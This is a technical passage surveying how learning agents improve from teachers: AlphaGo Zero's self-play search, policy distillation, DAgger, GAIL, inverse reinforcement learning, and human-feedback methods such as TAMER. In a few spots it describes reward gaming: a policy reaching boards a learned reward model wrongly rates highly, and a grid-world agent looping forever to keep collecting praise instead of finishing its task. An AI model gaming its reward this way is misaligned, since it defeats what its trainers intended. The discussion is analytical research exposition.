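The value output is not a critic in the 1983 sense, because it sends no temporal-difference error to the policy. It affects the policy indirectly, by influencing which moves the search selects. Errors in v can therefore make the search a worse teacher for a while, but the latest accepted player keeps producing new games, and their results correct v.

### Why the student can learn from itself

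A network can learn from a search that it guides itself, because the search can find information that the network lacks. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a toy example for one player. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left scores −3 and right scores 2. The untrained network gives every move a probability of 0.5 and predicts 0 for every unfinished position. By those probabilities, going right is worth −0.5 on average, so left looks better. But with about 1,000 simulations, the paper's variant of the search gives going right a probability of 98.4%, because it reaches both endings and favors the move that scores 2. All of the new information came from the scores at the ends of the game, not from the network.

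In a real game of Go, most simulations stop long before the end, so the search depends heavily on v. But the search combines many evaluations of later positions, which is usually better than a single evaluation of the current one. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games.

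The student does not have to close that gap. When p and v improve, the next search, which is the teacher, improves too, so p "chases this moving target" (Christiano, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*). In ordinary teacher-student training, the teacher stays fixed.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method, which they called expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained a network to copy a fixed search with 10,000 simulations per move. Without search, the network played about evenly with the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games. They then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the original, whereas doubling the original's simulations gave a win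 rate of only 56%. As they repeated the cycle, later networks playing without search comfortably beat the searches from earlier in training.

They also compared a network trained to copy only the search's chosen move with one trained to copy the share of simulations each move received. The two networks predicted the chosen move almost equally well, but the one trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. This is probably because the shares show when two moves are nearly equally good, so the network can be less accurate in choosing between those and more accurate where the choice matters.

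Expert iteration learned stronger Hex policies than the kind of policy gradient AlphaGo used in its second stage, and learned them faster. A policy gradient assigns credit among perhaps a hundred moves using only one result, while the search provides a separate target for each move. Dwarkesh Patel stresses this difference in his interview *Eric Jang* (2026). The search's suggestion is usually better than the policy's own, but this isn't guaranteed, so Patel overstates the case when he calls it strictly better every time.

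Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed what determines how far the teacher moves away from the student. The search probabilities approximate the policy y that maximizes

Σ_a y(a)Q(a) − λKL(p, y)

where KL(p, y) is the KL divergence of p from y, and λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows. A short search therefore stays close to the network, and a long one relies more on the values it has found. With few simulations and many legal moves, the search may never try some moves at all, and performance drops sharply.

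The KL penalty in RLHF usually takes the divergence in the other direction. More importantly, it ties the policy to a frozen reference model, while AlphaGo Zero measures the divergence from the current network, which keeps changing. Over many rounds, the game results can move AlphaGo Zero's policy any distance from its starting point. This is safe in Go because a policy that starts playing badly loses games.

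DeepMind still took precautions. It added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that any move could be tried. It also required each new network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before generating training data. Anthony and colleagues ran no such tests and did not find them necessary in Hex.

### From random moves to 100–0

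In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialized AI chips against 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then rated all the versions at five seconds per move:

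| Program | Training began with | Notable match | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human moves | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human moves | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human moves | 60–0 online against top professionals | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random moves | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result is weaker evidence against using human data than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added around 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same architecture and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It started from human moves and kept some hand-designed inputs, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11.

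DeepMind also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It matched the moves of professionals in 54% of positions, against 49% for the self-taught network of the three-day run. But the self-taught player, which was rewarded only for winning, was beating it within 24 hours of training.

### What the method needs from the rules

AlphaGo Zero started with the exact rules of Go, which determine the legal moves, the position after each move and the score of a finished game. Other games have such rules, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that DeepMind's later AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess and shogi too.

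Even Go needed a small adjustment to make its score exact. In the interview with Patel, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that human players stop when they agree that the game is over and agree on who controls what. A program cannot settle a score that way, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts stones and surrounded points mechanically, including stones that a person would see are doomed. Its matches used Chinese rules, but the difference did little harm because a player can continue until no doomed stones are left on the board.

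The test also has to be easy to run millions of times. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, 4.9 million games required more than a trillion simulations. People could not have judged even the final positions of all those games. Because a computer does the judging, the process keeps getting cheaper as hardware and software improve. KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed for a strong Go player 40-fold, and Jang estimates that rebuilding one today would cost a few thousand dollars.

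The rules have to be exact because they are the fixed critic, and nothing else in the system can correct them. If a bug in the toy game changed the −3 to +5, the search would lead the player to the worst ending, and more simulations would only make that mistake more certain.

Go also has the advantage that someone wins even when both players move at random, so a program can learn from the first game onward. A program that guessed at mathematical proofs at random would fail an exact checker almost every time, leaving it little to learn from.

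Many tasks lack one or more of these properties. A drug trial can have a clear result, but it takes years and no one can run a million of them. Tests can check much of what a computer program does, and developers now use such checks to train language models. A summary of an article has no final score to compute. Christiano hoped to use the loop outside games by replacing the tree search with another way of improving on a quick answer, such as splitting a question into parts and having the model answer each one. A commenter on his post objected that a game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality, while repeated question-answering has no equivalent event.

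The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar point about RLHF in August 2024, asking how one could give an objective reward for summarizing an article. The Decoder reported his thought experiment of an AlphaGo trained with RLHF. People would pick the board position they preferred from each pair, and about 100,000 of these comparisons would train a reward model to predict their preferences. The policy would then learn to reach boards that the model scored highly. Some of those boards might be losing positions unlike any that people had compared, and training would keep rewarding them because it wouldn't use the game's final score.

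## Policy distillation: a student network copies a trained agent

In ordinary distillation, unlike in AlphaGo Zero, the teacher finishes training before the student starts. The usual reason for training a student is that a large network is often easier to train well, but a small one that behaves the same way takes less computation to run.

In 2015, DeepMind trained student networks to copy teacher agents that played Atari games. The teachers had learned from the game score, but the students never received it.

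### Soft targets

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name "distillation" and the basic method, which it applied to image and speech recognition. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed a large group of models into one small model.

The label on a photograph of a BMW gives only the right answer. A trained network also gives small probabilities to wrong answers, and it is much more likely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues wanted the student to learn these similarities between classes too, but the probabilities are often too small to affect training. For one handwritten 2, the teacher might give a probability of 10⁻⁶ to the digit 3 and 10⁻⁹ to the digit 7, and for another 2 it might do the reverse.

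Their solution was to soften the probabilities. A network computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(z(j)/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. At τ = 20, counting only these three digits, the first 2 above gets a probability of 0.54 for "2", 0.27 for "3" and 0.19 for "7". The student trains at the same high temperature and uses τ = 1 after training.

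On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. The large network had trained on shifted copies of the images, which the smaller one never saw, so some of what the large network learned from those copies must have reached the smaller one through the soft targets.

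Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

### From predicted scores to action probabilities

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) used deep Q-networks (DQN) as teachers, each trained on one Atari game. A DQN predicts the return Q for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction, so it has no separate actor.

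Each teacher played its game while the program stored the screens and the teacher's Q-values in a buffer that held ten hours of play. After every new hour, the student trained on samples from the buffer. A student needed 500 hours of play in total, less than half of what its teacher had used.

Q-values are not probabilities, so Rusu and colleagues compared three ways to copy them. Suppose the teacher's Q-values for three actions are 2.00, 1.98 and 1.90.

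- **Match the Q-values.** The student minimizes the squared difference from the teacher's numbers. A student that outputs 1.98, 2.00 and 1.90 has an error of only 0.0008 but picks the wrong action. One that outputs 2.50, 2.48 and 2.40 has an error of 0.75 and picks the right one.
- **Match the best action.** The student learns that the first action is correct and the others are wrong. This treats a near-tie as a certainty, and if the teacher's Q-values are slightly off, the student learns the mistake at full strength.
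- **Match softmax probabilities.** The student minimizes the KL divergence of the teacher's probabilities from its own. At τ = 1, the teacher's probabilities would be 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, which hardly favors any action. At τ = 0.01, they are 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0.

Rusu and colleagues tried four temperatures and chose 0.01. Hinton's classifiers were too certain and needed softening, but differences between Q-values are often tiny, because one action lasts a fraction of a second and the player can usually make up for it later. So here the temperature had to sharpen the targets. With students the same size as their teachers, the scores were:

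| Game | Teacher | Q-values | Best action | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 102.9 | 235.9 | 287.8 |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 26.7 |
| Pong | 16.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Q*bert | 4,589.8 | 5,607.3 | 6,773.5 | 7,112.8 |

All games in this test began from positions that expert human players had reached, so a student could not do well by memorizing a fixed sequence of moves.

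### Smaller students and combined students

The teachers had about 1.69 million parameters. Over ten games, students with a quarter as many parameters averaged 108% of their teachers' scores, those with 7% as many averaged 102%, and those with 4% as many averaged 84%. Results varied widely between games. In Space Invaders, the three sizes of student reached only 79%, 49% and 21% of the teacher's score.

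The student beats its teacher with a quarter of the parameters, which is surprising because a small DQN trained directly on the game does considerably worse than a large one. Rusu and colleagues suspect that DQN needs the extra capacity during training, when the network has to represent a series of policies and quickly learn new values, and that the final policy is simpler. Distillation may also smooth out some of the noise in the teacher's choices. Any such improvement is a side effect, because nothing in the student's loss favors a higher score.

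Distillation also combined several agents into one. A DQN trained on three games at once reached 83.5% of the scores of three separate DQNs, while a student of the same size, trained to copy those three, reached 116.9%. A student four times the size of a single teacher learned ten games and reached 89.3% of its teachers' scores. In preliminary tests, a DQN trained on all ten did no better than chance on most of them. One likely reason is that scores are on very different scales in different games, which makes it hard for one network to learn the values for all of them. The student instead learns to copy probabilities, which are on the same scale in every game.

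### When the student drifts

Rusu's student networks trained only on states that their teachers had visited. Training this way can fail badly, because a student's own mistakes take it to states that the teacher never visited.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used a racing game to demonstrate the problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple program learned to predict the steering from the image on the screen. The program kept falling off, and more laps of human driving did not help. The laps were very similar, and a good driver rarely comes close to the edge, so the data contained almost no examples of how to get back to the middle.

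Suppose that a task takes T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the student chooses a different action from the expert, measured on states that the expert visits. If J is the total cost, then

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can affect every later step. At each of the T steps, the student makes its first mistake with a probability of at most about ε. After that it may be in a state unlike any in its training data, where ε no longer applies, and it could incur the full cost on each of up to T remaining steps. A lap of the track takes about 1,000 steering decisions. With one error in 10,000 decisions, the bound allows an extra cost of 100 per lap, although the student would make only 0.1 errors per lap if it stayed on the expert's path. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to tasks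 where the cost does grow with the square of T.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the student trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. The student performs the task, which takes it to states of its own.
3. The expert provides the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the student and returns to step 2.

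With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate on states the students themselves reached, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after.

A lap in which the student drives the first part and the expert drives the rest shows why T is no longer squared. Letting the student drive one step longer matters only if the two would choose different actions at that step. This happens with probability ε on average and adds at most u. Going from an all-expert lap to an all-student lap takes T of these changes, so together they add at most uTε. If u is 5, one error in 10,000 decisions now adds only 0.5 per lap, apart from the constant.

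The better bound depends on an expert that can recover from the student's mistakes. The racing game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. If a fallen kart stayed off the track for good, u could be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee would be no better than the old one. The student must also be able to match the expert on the new states, or ε will be large.

In the racing game, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of DAgger and did not fall at all after 15. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that could see the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student trained only on its games often got stuck right in front of one. With DAgger, the student got stuck in the early rounds, received the correct action for that position, and learned to get out.

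A teacher network can label thousands of extra states with far less effort than a human expert. Rusu and colleagues did well without these extra labels, perhaps partly because their teachers took a random action 5% of the time and so had to recover from some bad moves. Still, *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) reports that several later studies got better results when the student chose most of the actions during distillation, and so learned mostly from states it had reached itself. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

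### Adding a reward to the copying

The student needs rewards to do better than the expert. But at first it can go a long time without earning any, so several researchers have combined copying the expert with learning from rewards.

Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, added a teacher to an actor-critic system. The teacher can be a simple hand-written controller or a person. At each step, the system blends the teacher's action a_T with the actor's action a, plus some random noise n:

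action = k(a + n) + (1 − k)a_T

The same number k, between 0 and 1, divides the learning between the two sources:

w ← w + α[kδn + (1 − k)(a_T − a)]∇a

Here w stands for the actor's weights, δ is the temporal-difference error, and ∇a is the direction of weight change that increases a. When k is 0, the teacher is in control and the actor learns to copy it. When k is 1, the system is an ordinary actor-critic. Each part of the task has its own k, which rises as the system visits that part more often and slowly falls if the visits stop. The actor therefore takes over first in familiar situations.

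In earlier designs of this kind, δ also multiplied the correction a_T − a. Rosenstein and Barto objected that an untrained critic often gets δ wrong. If δ is mistakenly negative, the actor moves away from the teacher's action just when it most needs help. In their rule, the critic's errors can't reverse the teacher's corrections.

In one of their tests, the system had to steer a simulated ship through a current to a goal. The teacher always pointed the ship straight at the goal and took 1,111 seconds, while the best possible route takes 537. The system reached the goal from the first trial, improved quickly over about 100 trials and then slowly approached the best route. In *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, Rosenstein and Barto used the method on a real robot arm. Its performance got worse for the first 10 to 20 trials, because the untrained actor's commands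 were close to zero and slowed the arm down. After 120 trials, the arm used about 20% less effort than under the teacher alone. Further input from the teacher could quickly undo what the actor had learned from the reward, a problem they had not solved.

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with large networks at DeepMind. The student learns from its own play and minimizes

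L = L_RL − λ Σ_a π_T(a|s) ln π_S(a|s)

L_RL is an ordinary actor-critic loss. The second term is a distillation loss with weight λ, where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_S the student's. The states s come from the student's play, as in DAgger.

The tests covered 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, such as finding a goal in a maze. A score of 100 means that the agent matches or exceeds human performance on every task. The teacher was a smaller network than the students and had scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of training.

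| Weight of the teacher, λ | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

When the teacher's weight stayed constant, the student learned fast but stopped improving near the teacher's level, well below what it could have reached without a teacher. It did best when the teacher's weight fell to zero early. The automatic method trained many students at once and periodically had weaker ones copy the network weights and settings of stronger ones, so researchers didn't have to set the schedule by hand. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model is a similar term, but it normally stays on throughout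 training.

With a separate expert teacher for each task, the student scored 73.8. It reached a score of 50 in about a tenth of the frames it needed without teachers, not counting the frames used to train the teachers.

In a game of laser tag against a single opponent, players met so rarely that even the teacher trained only on that game learned nothing. The student mastered it by using what it had learned from the teacher for a version with three opponents, and the automatic method soon reduced the single-opponent teacher's weight to zero. In one maze task, the player had to remember the layout after returning to a random position. The teachers provided only actions, but the student learned to remember the maze because it could not predict those actions otherwise.

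### Inferring a reward from behavior

All these students need either a teacher to copy or a reward to earn. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started from expert behavior and tried to infer the reward the expert was pursuing, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. One attraction is that a reward can still apply when a copied policy no longer works. If someone moves the charger, a robot that has only memorized the route can't find it, but one that knows the rewards for collecting cans and being rescued can learn a new route.

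A reward function explains the expert's behavior if no other behavior would earn more reward. Usually, many reward functions meet this condition. For example, if every situation has the same reward, all behavior is equally good, so that reward function explains any behavior.

The can-collecting robot from the beginning has the same problem. Suppose an expert robot with a low battery always recharges. A can is worth 1, and a rescue is worth some unknown amount x. With γ = 0.9, recharging returns 2.7 and searching returns 1 + 0.9x, so the expert's choice shows only that x is less than 1.89. The true value of −3 fits, but so do 0 and +1, even though +1 would reward the robot for being rescued. If the value of a can is unknown too, the expert might recharge simply because recharging itself is rewarded.

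Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the expert's behavior stand out most clearly from the alternatives. This gives a single answer, but not necessarily the true one. Watching the expert under different conditions can also help. If the expert still recharges in an office where a charged robot finds only one can, then 0.9 must be greater than 1 + 0.9x, so x is below −0.11 and rescues do carry a penalty.

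*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines another, less obvious difficulty. Inferring a reward from behavior requires an assumption about how the two are related, such as that the expert always acts optimally, but people don't always do so. If a person recharges the robot too early out of habit, a program that assumes perfect choices will infer that the person values a full battery.

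### Imitation through a learned reward

Performing as well as the expert may not require the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for a car might be the time spent in each lane and the number of collisions. Their program looks for weights under which the expert does better than every policy found so far, trains a new policy on the resulting reward, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a clear advantage. By then the policy's average features are close to the expert's, so its return is close too, whatever the true weights are.

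*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward in this loop as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, made it an actual classifier. Their method, GAIL, has a policy network and a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator receives a situation and an action and outputs D, the probability that the pair came from the student rather than the expert. Training changes the discriminator to increase

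(average of ln D over the student's behavior) + (average of ln(1 − D) over the expert's behavior)

and changes the policy to reduce it. The policy is in effect doing reinforcement learning with −ln D as its reward. An action that the discriminator attributes to the student with D = 0.9 earns 0.11, and one with D = 0.1 earns 2.30.

Because the policy learns from the whole return, it also gains from actions that lead back to situations where the expert would be. GAIL therefore deals with drift without asking the expert for new labels. But it needs many steps in the environment. Ho and Ermon found that it took about as many as training the expert from the true reward.

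They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while plain copying never got above 60%. Plain copying needed less data on one task, reaching a target with a simple arm. Methods using Abbeel and Ng's kind of weighted features did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot, probably because no weighting of those features described what the expert was doing.

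So networks were learning from learned rewards well before companies trained chat assistants with RLHF. Unlike most reward models, though, the discriminator keeps receiving new examples from the current policy, so it can correct a mistakenly high reward once the policy starts to exploit it. If training succeeds completely, the student behaves the same as the expert, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere, and every action earns the same reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because it leaves no usable reward.

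### Demonstrations and judgements

A person's judgements can supply information about the reward that demonstrations leave out. Someone in the office might watch two recordings of the robot with the low battery. In one, it collects a can and then needs rescuing. In the other, it stands still for both steps and collects nothing. A good robot would do neither, so an expert's demonstrations would include neither. If the person prefers the second recording, and discounts later rewards as the robot does, then 1 + 0.9x is less than 0, so x, the reward for a rescue, is below −1.11. This one comparison shows that the penalty for a rescue is larger than the reward for a can, which the expert's behavior in the original office could not show.

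But neither recording shows the charger, so a robot that learned only from this comparison would still have to discover recharging for itself.

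## TAMER and COACH: people give the feedback directly

A person can teach a program by watching it attempt a task and pressing one button for good and another for bad, instead of demonstrating the task. Between 2000 and 2017, several research groups combined this kind of feedback with their existing reinforcement learning methods. They disagreed about what a press means. It could be a reward, which the learner adds to later rewards. It could be a judgment of a single action, which the learner doesn't add to later judgments. Or it could be an advantage, which compares the action with what the learner usually does.

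The choice matters most when the person stops giving feedback. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery and can also stand still. With γ = 0.9, searching returns −1.7, standing still returns 0 and recharging returns 2.7. A trainer praises the robot when it does better than before, and stops once it reliably recharges. Whether the robot keeps what it has learned then depends on how the program treats the lack of feedback.

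### Presses as reward

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat in virtual rooms. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as changing the subject, introducing two users or staying quiet. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as weaker feedback. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report that over five months in 2000, the program took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback 3,171 times from 254 users. It learned a separate policy for each user with a policy gradient method, and mixed the policies of the users in the room.

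Cobot's average reward fell, so by the usual measure it got worse. Isbell and colleagues think that users grew bored with some of its actions, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback of either kind. The most active trainer, User M, gave feedback 594 times and loved "roll calls", a word game in which users sign up to a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky". Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M with a probability of 0.99, yet User M gave feedback less often, so the imagined trainer is realistic.

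In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues had a person give the rewards in a complete actor-critic system (*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*). Their controller moved a simulated robot arm in response to electrical signals from a volunteer's muscles. The actor set the speeds of the elbow and wrist every 5 milliseconds, and the critic learned from temporal-difference errors, much as in 1983. A user saw the arm's posture and the target posture together and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Without a press, the reward was 0. After the user had spent less than ten minutes training it, the arm stayed on target for most of a test with muscle signals from a different day.

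In Barto's terms, this user replaces the fixed critic. The adaptive critic stays and learns to predict how much praise is coming, which causes trouble with the imagined trainer. Suppose the robot has earned enough praise for recharging that its critic predicts 0.8. The first time the trainer says nothing, and leaving aside any later praise,

δ = 0 − 0.8 = −0.8

and the robot becomes less likely to recharge, although it did what the trainer wanted. If the silence continues, the critic's prediction falls to 0 and the penalty disappears. How much the robot has unlearned by then depends on the step sizes. The reward also favors relapse, since a robot that goes back to searching and then improves again earns fresh praise, while one that always recharges earns none.

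A trainer who never stops praising can also teach an agent to avoid finishing its task. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, simulated a trainer for a small grid world who gave +1 for each correct step, 0 for most wrong ones and +5 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the best route to the goal takes nine steps and returns about 12, while stepping forward and back forever returns about 50. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, did poorly with this trainer because it learned to avoid the goal.

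The loop has a higher return than correct behavior only because reaching the goal ends the praise. If the task went on forever, correct behavior would have a return of 100. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in tasks that never end, maximizing the sum of right-or-wrong feedback produces the behavior the trainer wants.

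People also use reward buttons for more than judging past actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning on the sum of the person's reward and one from the environment. People meant some of their rewards to guide the robot's next action, but Q-learning can only treat these as praise for what the robot has just done. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a way to offer guidance, learning improved significantly on several measures.

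### TAMER: predicting the presses

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that a press is not a reward to add up. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict what the trainer will press and then chooses the action with the best prediction. At each step:

1. The program adds up the trainer's presses since the last step, positive for one key and negative for the other. The total is h, and several presses make it stronger.
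2. If h is 0, the program learns nothing from the step, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied.
3. Otherwise, it compares h with its own prediction Ĥ(s, a) and corrects the prediction.
4. It takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the new situation.

In Knox and Stone's experiments, Ĥ is a weighted sum of features x that describe the situation and the action, and the correction is

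w ← w + α(h − Ĥ(s, a))x

This is supervised learning, with the person's presses as labels. It does not train the program to copy actions, since the labels are scores.

In a fast task, the program also has to work out which action a press refers to. People need at least 0.2 seconds to respond, and by then a program that acts every 0.15 seconds has started another action. Knox and Stone therefore assume a probability distribution for the delay and use it to divide the credit among recent steps. Suppose that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely, and a press comes just as a step ends. That step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program mixes the features of these steps in the same proportions, predicts h from the mixture and corrects the weights as before.

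Knox and Stone don't add up the presses because the trainer has already looked ahead. An attentive trainer who understands the task can mentally estimate an action's long-term effects, as a critic would. When the robot turns toward the charger, the trainer can praise it at once, knowing that three cans will follow. The presses then already define a policy, and summing them would add work for no benefit.

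Knox and Stone convert Sarsa, which learns Q-values from temporal-difference errors, into TAMER with four changes: they set γ to 0, replace the reward with the trainer's feedback h, remove the eligibility traces and skip the steps without feedback. Setting γ to 0 removes the adaptive critic entirely, but the robot still recharges because the trainer will praise that action.

TAMER's short-sightedness means that the trainer has to micromanage, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) concede in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*. They also found that earlier projects, including Cobot and the prosthesis controller, had been short-sighted, though less so than TAMER. The prosthesis controller, for example, was short-sighted despite its high γ of 0.99, because each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so the weight of a future reward halved with about every third of a second of delay.

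*Policy Shaping* (Griffith and colleagues, 2013) describes a related method that also drops the numerical prediction. It uses feedback as direct labels on the policy, so praise is treated as evidence that an action was right rather than as a quantity to maximize.

### Tetris, a car and a bowling game

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris, in which a player places falling pieces to complete and clear horizontal lines. Nine people, some of whom could not program, trained it. After two practice runs, each person started again with an untrained copy. These copies cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. The best comparable method that learned a value function from the game score cleared 5 lines in its third game and 50 after about 120 games.

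Methods that searched directly for a good policy did far better than TAMER in the long run. One cleared 348,895 lines per game after 5,000 games, and another cleared 586,103 after 3,000, though neither learned anything in its first 100 games. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach it any more. Once they stopped, TAMER couldn't improve, because it never used the Tetris score, which would have continued to reward better play.

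The second task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. Nineteen people trained TAMER for 20 attempts at a time. Knox and Stone compared it with two Sarsa programs, one tuned to do well over the first 3 attempts and the other over 20. On average, TAMER beat the first program throughout. It beat the second for the first five attempts and then did about as well. The five best trainers consistently beat both programs, while the five worst did somewhat worse than the second. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

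TAMER's weighted sums do not work well on raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a deep network that predicts feedback from the screen, and stored every piece of feedback so that the network could learn from it many times. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play the Atari game Bowling, which A3C fails to learn even with 50 to 100 million steps of training. All nine programs scored at least as high as their trainers, and six scored higher.

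This is good evidence for Barto and Dietterich's point that people can grade what they cannot do well themselves. But bowling is easy to grade because the trainer sees the result within seconds. If the pins took an hour to fall, the trainer would have to guess. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, before giving feedback. Warnell and colleagues got better scores when they spread the credit evenly over about four seconds than when they used a distribution that favored shorter delays.

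### When praise fades

The imagined trainer's silence does no harm in TAMER, because the program skips silent steps and keeps its predictions. But many trainers praise less and less before they stop, which can be a problem.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Using TAMER, they first trained it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, praising it with many rapid presses. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They praised it with a single press, and it drove forward. The model had predicted a large h for staying, so the small h from a single press counted as an error, and the correction pulled the prediction for staying below the one for driving.

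Praising partial improvement causes another difficulty. Suppose the can-collecting robot used to search and now stands still, and the trainer praises it for that. Standing still now has the highest Ĥ, so the robot always chooses it. If the trainer then gives no feedback, the robot never tries the charger, so the trainer has to punish the action they just praised. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards like this and wanted a model that could adapt. Until it has adapted, though, the model averages the old and new standards.

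### Do people judge the action or the change?

TAMER treats feedback as a function of the situation and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback also depends on how the learner has been behaving. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile quickly without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

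The dog's walks were in fact fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it cut straight across the green tiles, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe path, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. All the trainers therefore judged the same first step in the same place:

| First two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of round three |
|---|---|
| Across the green tiles | +9.8 |
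| Safe detour | −18.3 |
| Shortest safe path | −10.8 |

Trainers praised a step when it was an improvement and punished the same step when it was not. Fatigue cannot explain this change from praise to punishment, though it could explain why earlier researchers saw trainers give less feedback over time.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. For a robot that nearly always searches, V(low) is about −1.7, so standing still has an advantage of +1.7. For one that nearly always recharges, V(low) is about 2.7, so standing still has an advantage of −2.7. The advantage of recharging falls from +4.4 to 0 as the robot adopts it. An ideal trainer who reported advantages would therefore praise standing still at first, punish it later, and stop praising recharging once the robot had learned to do it.

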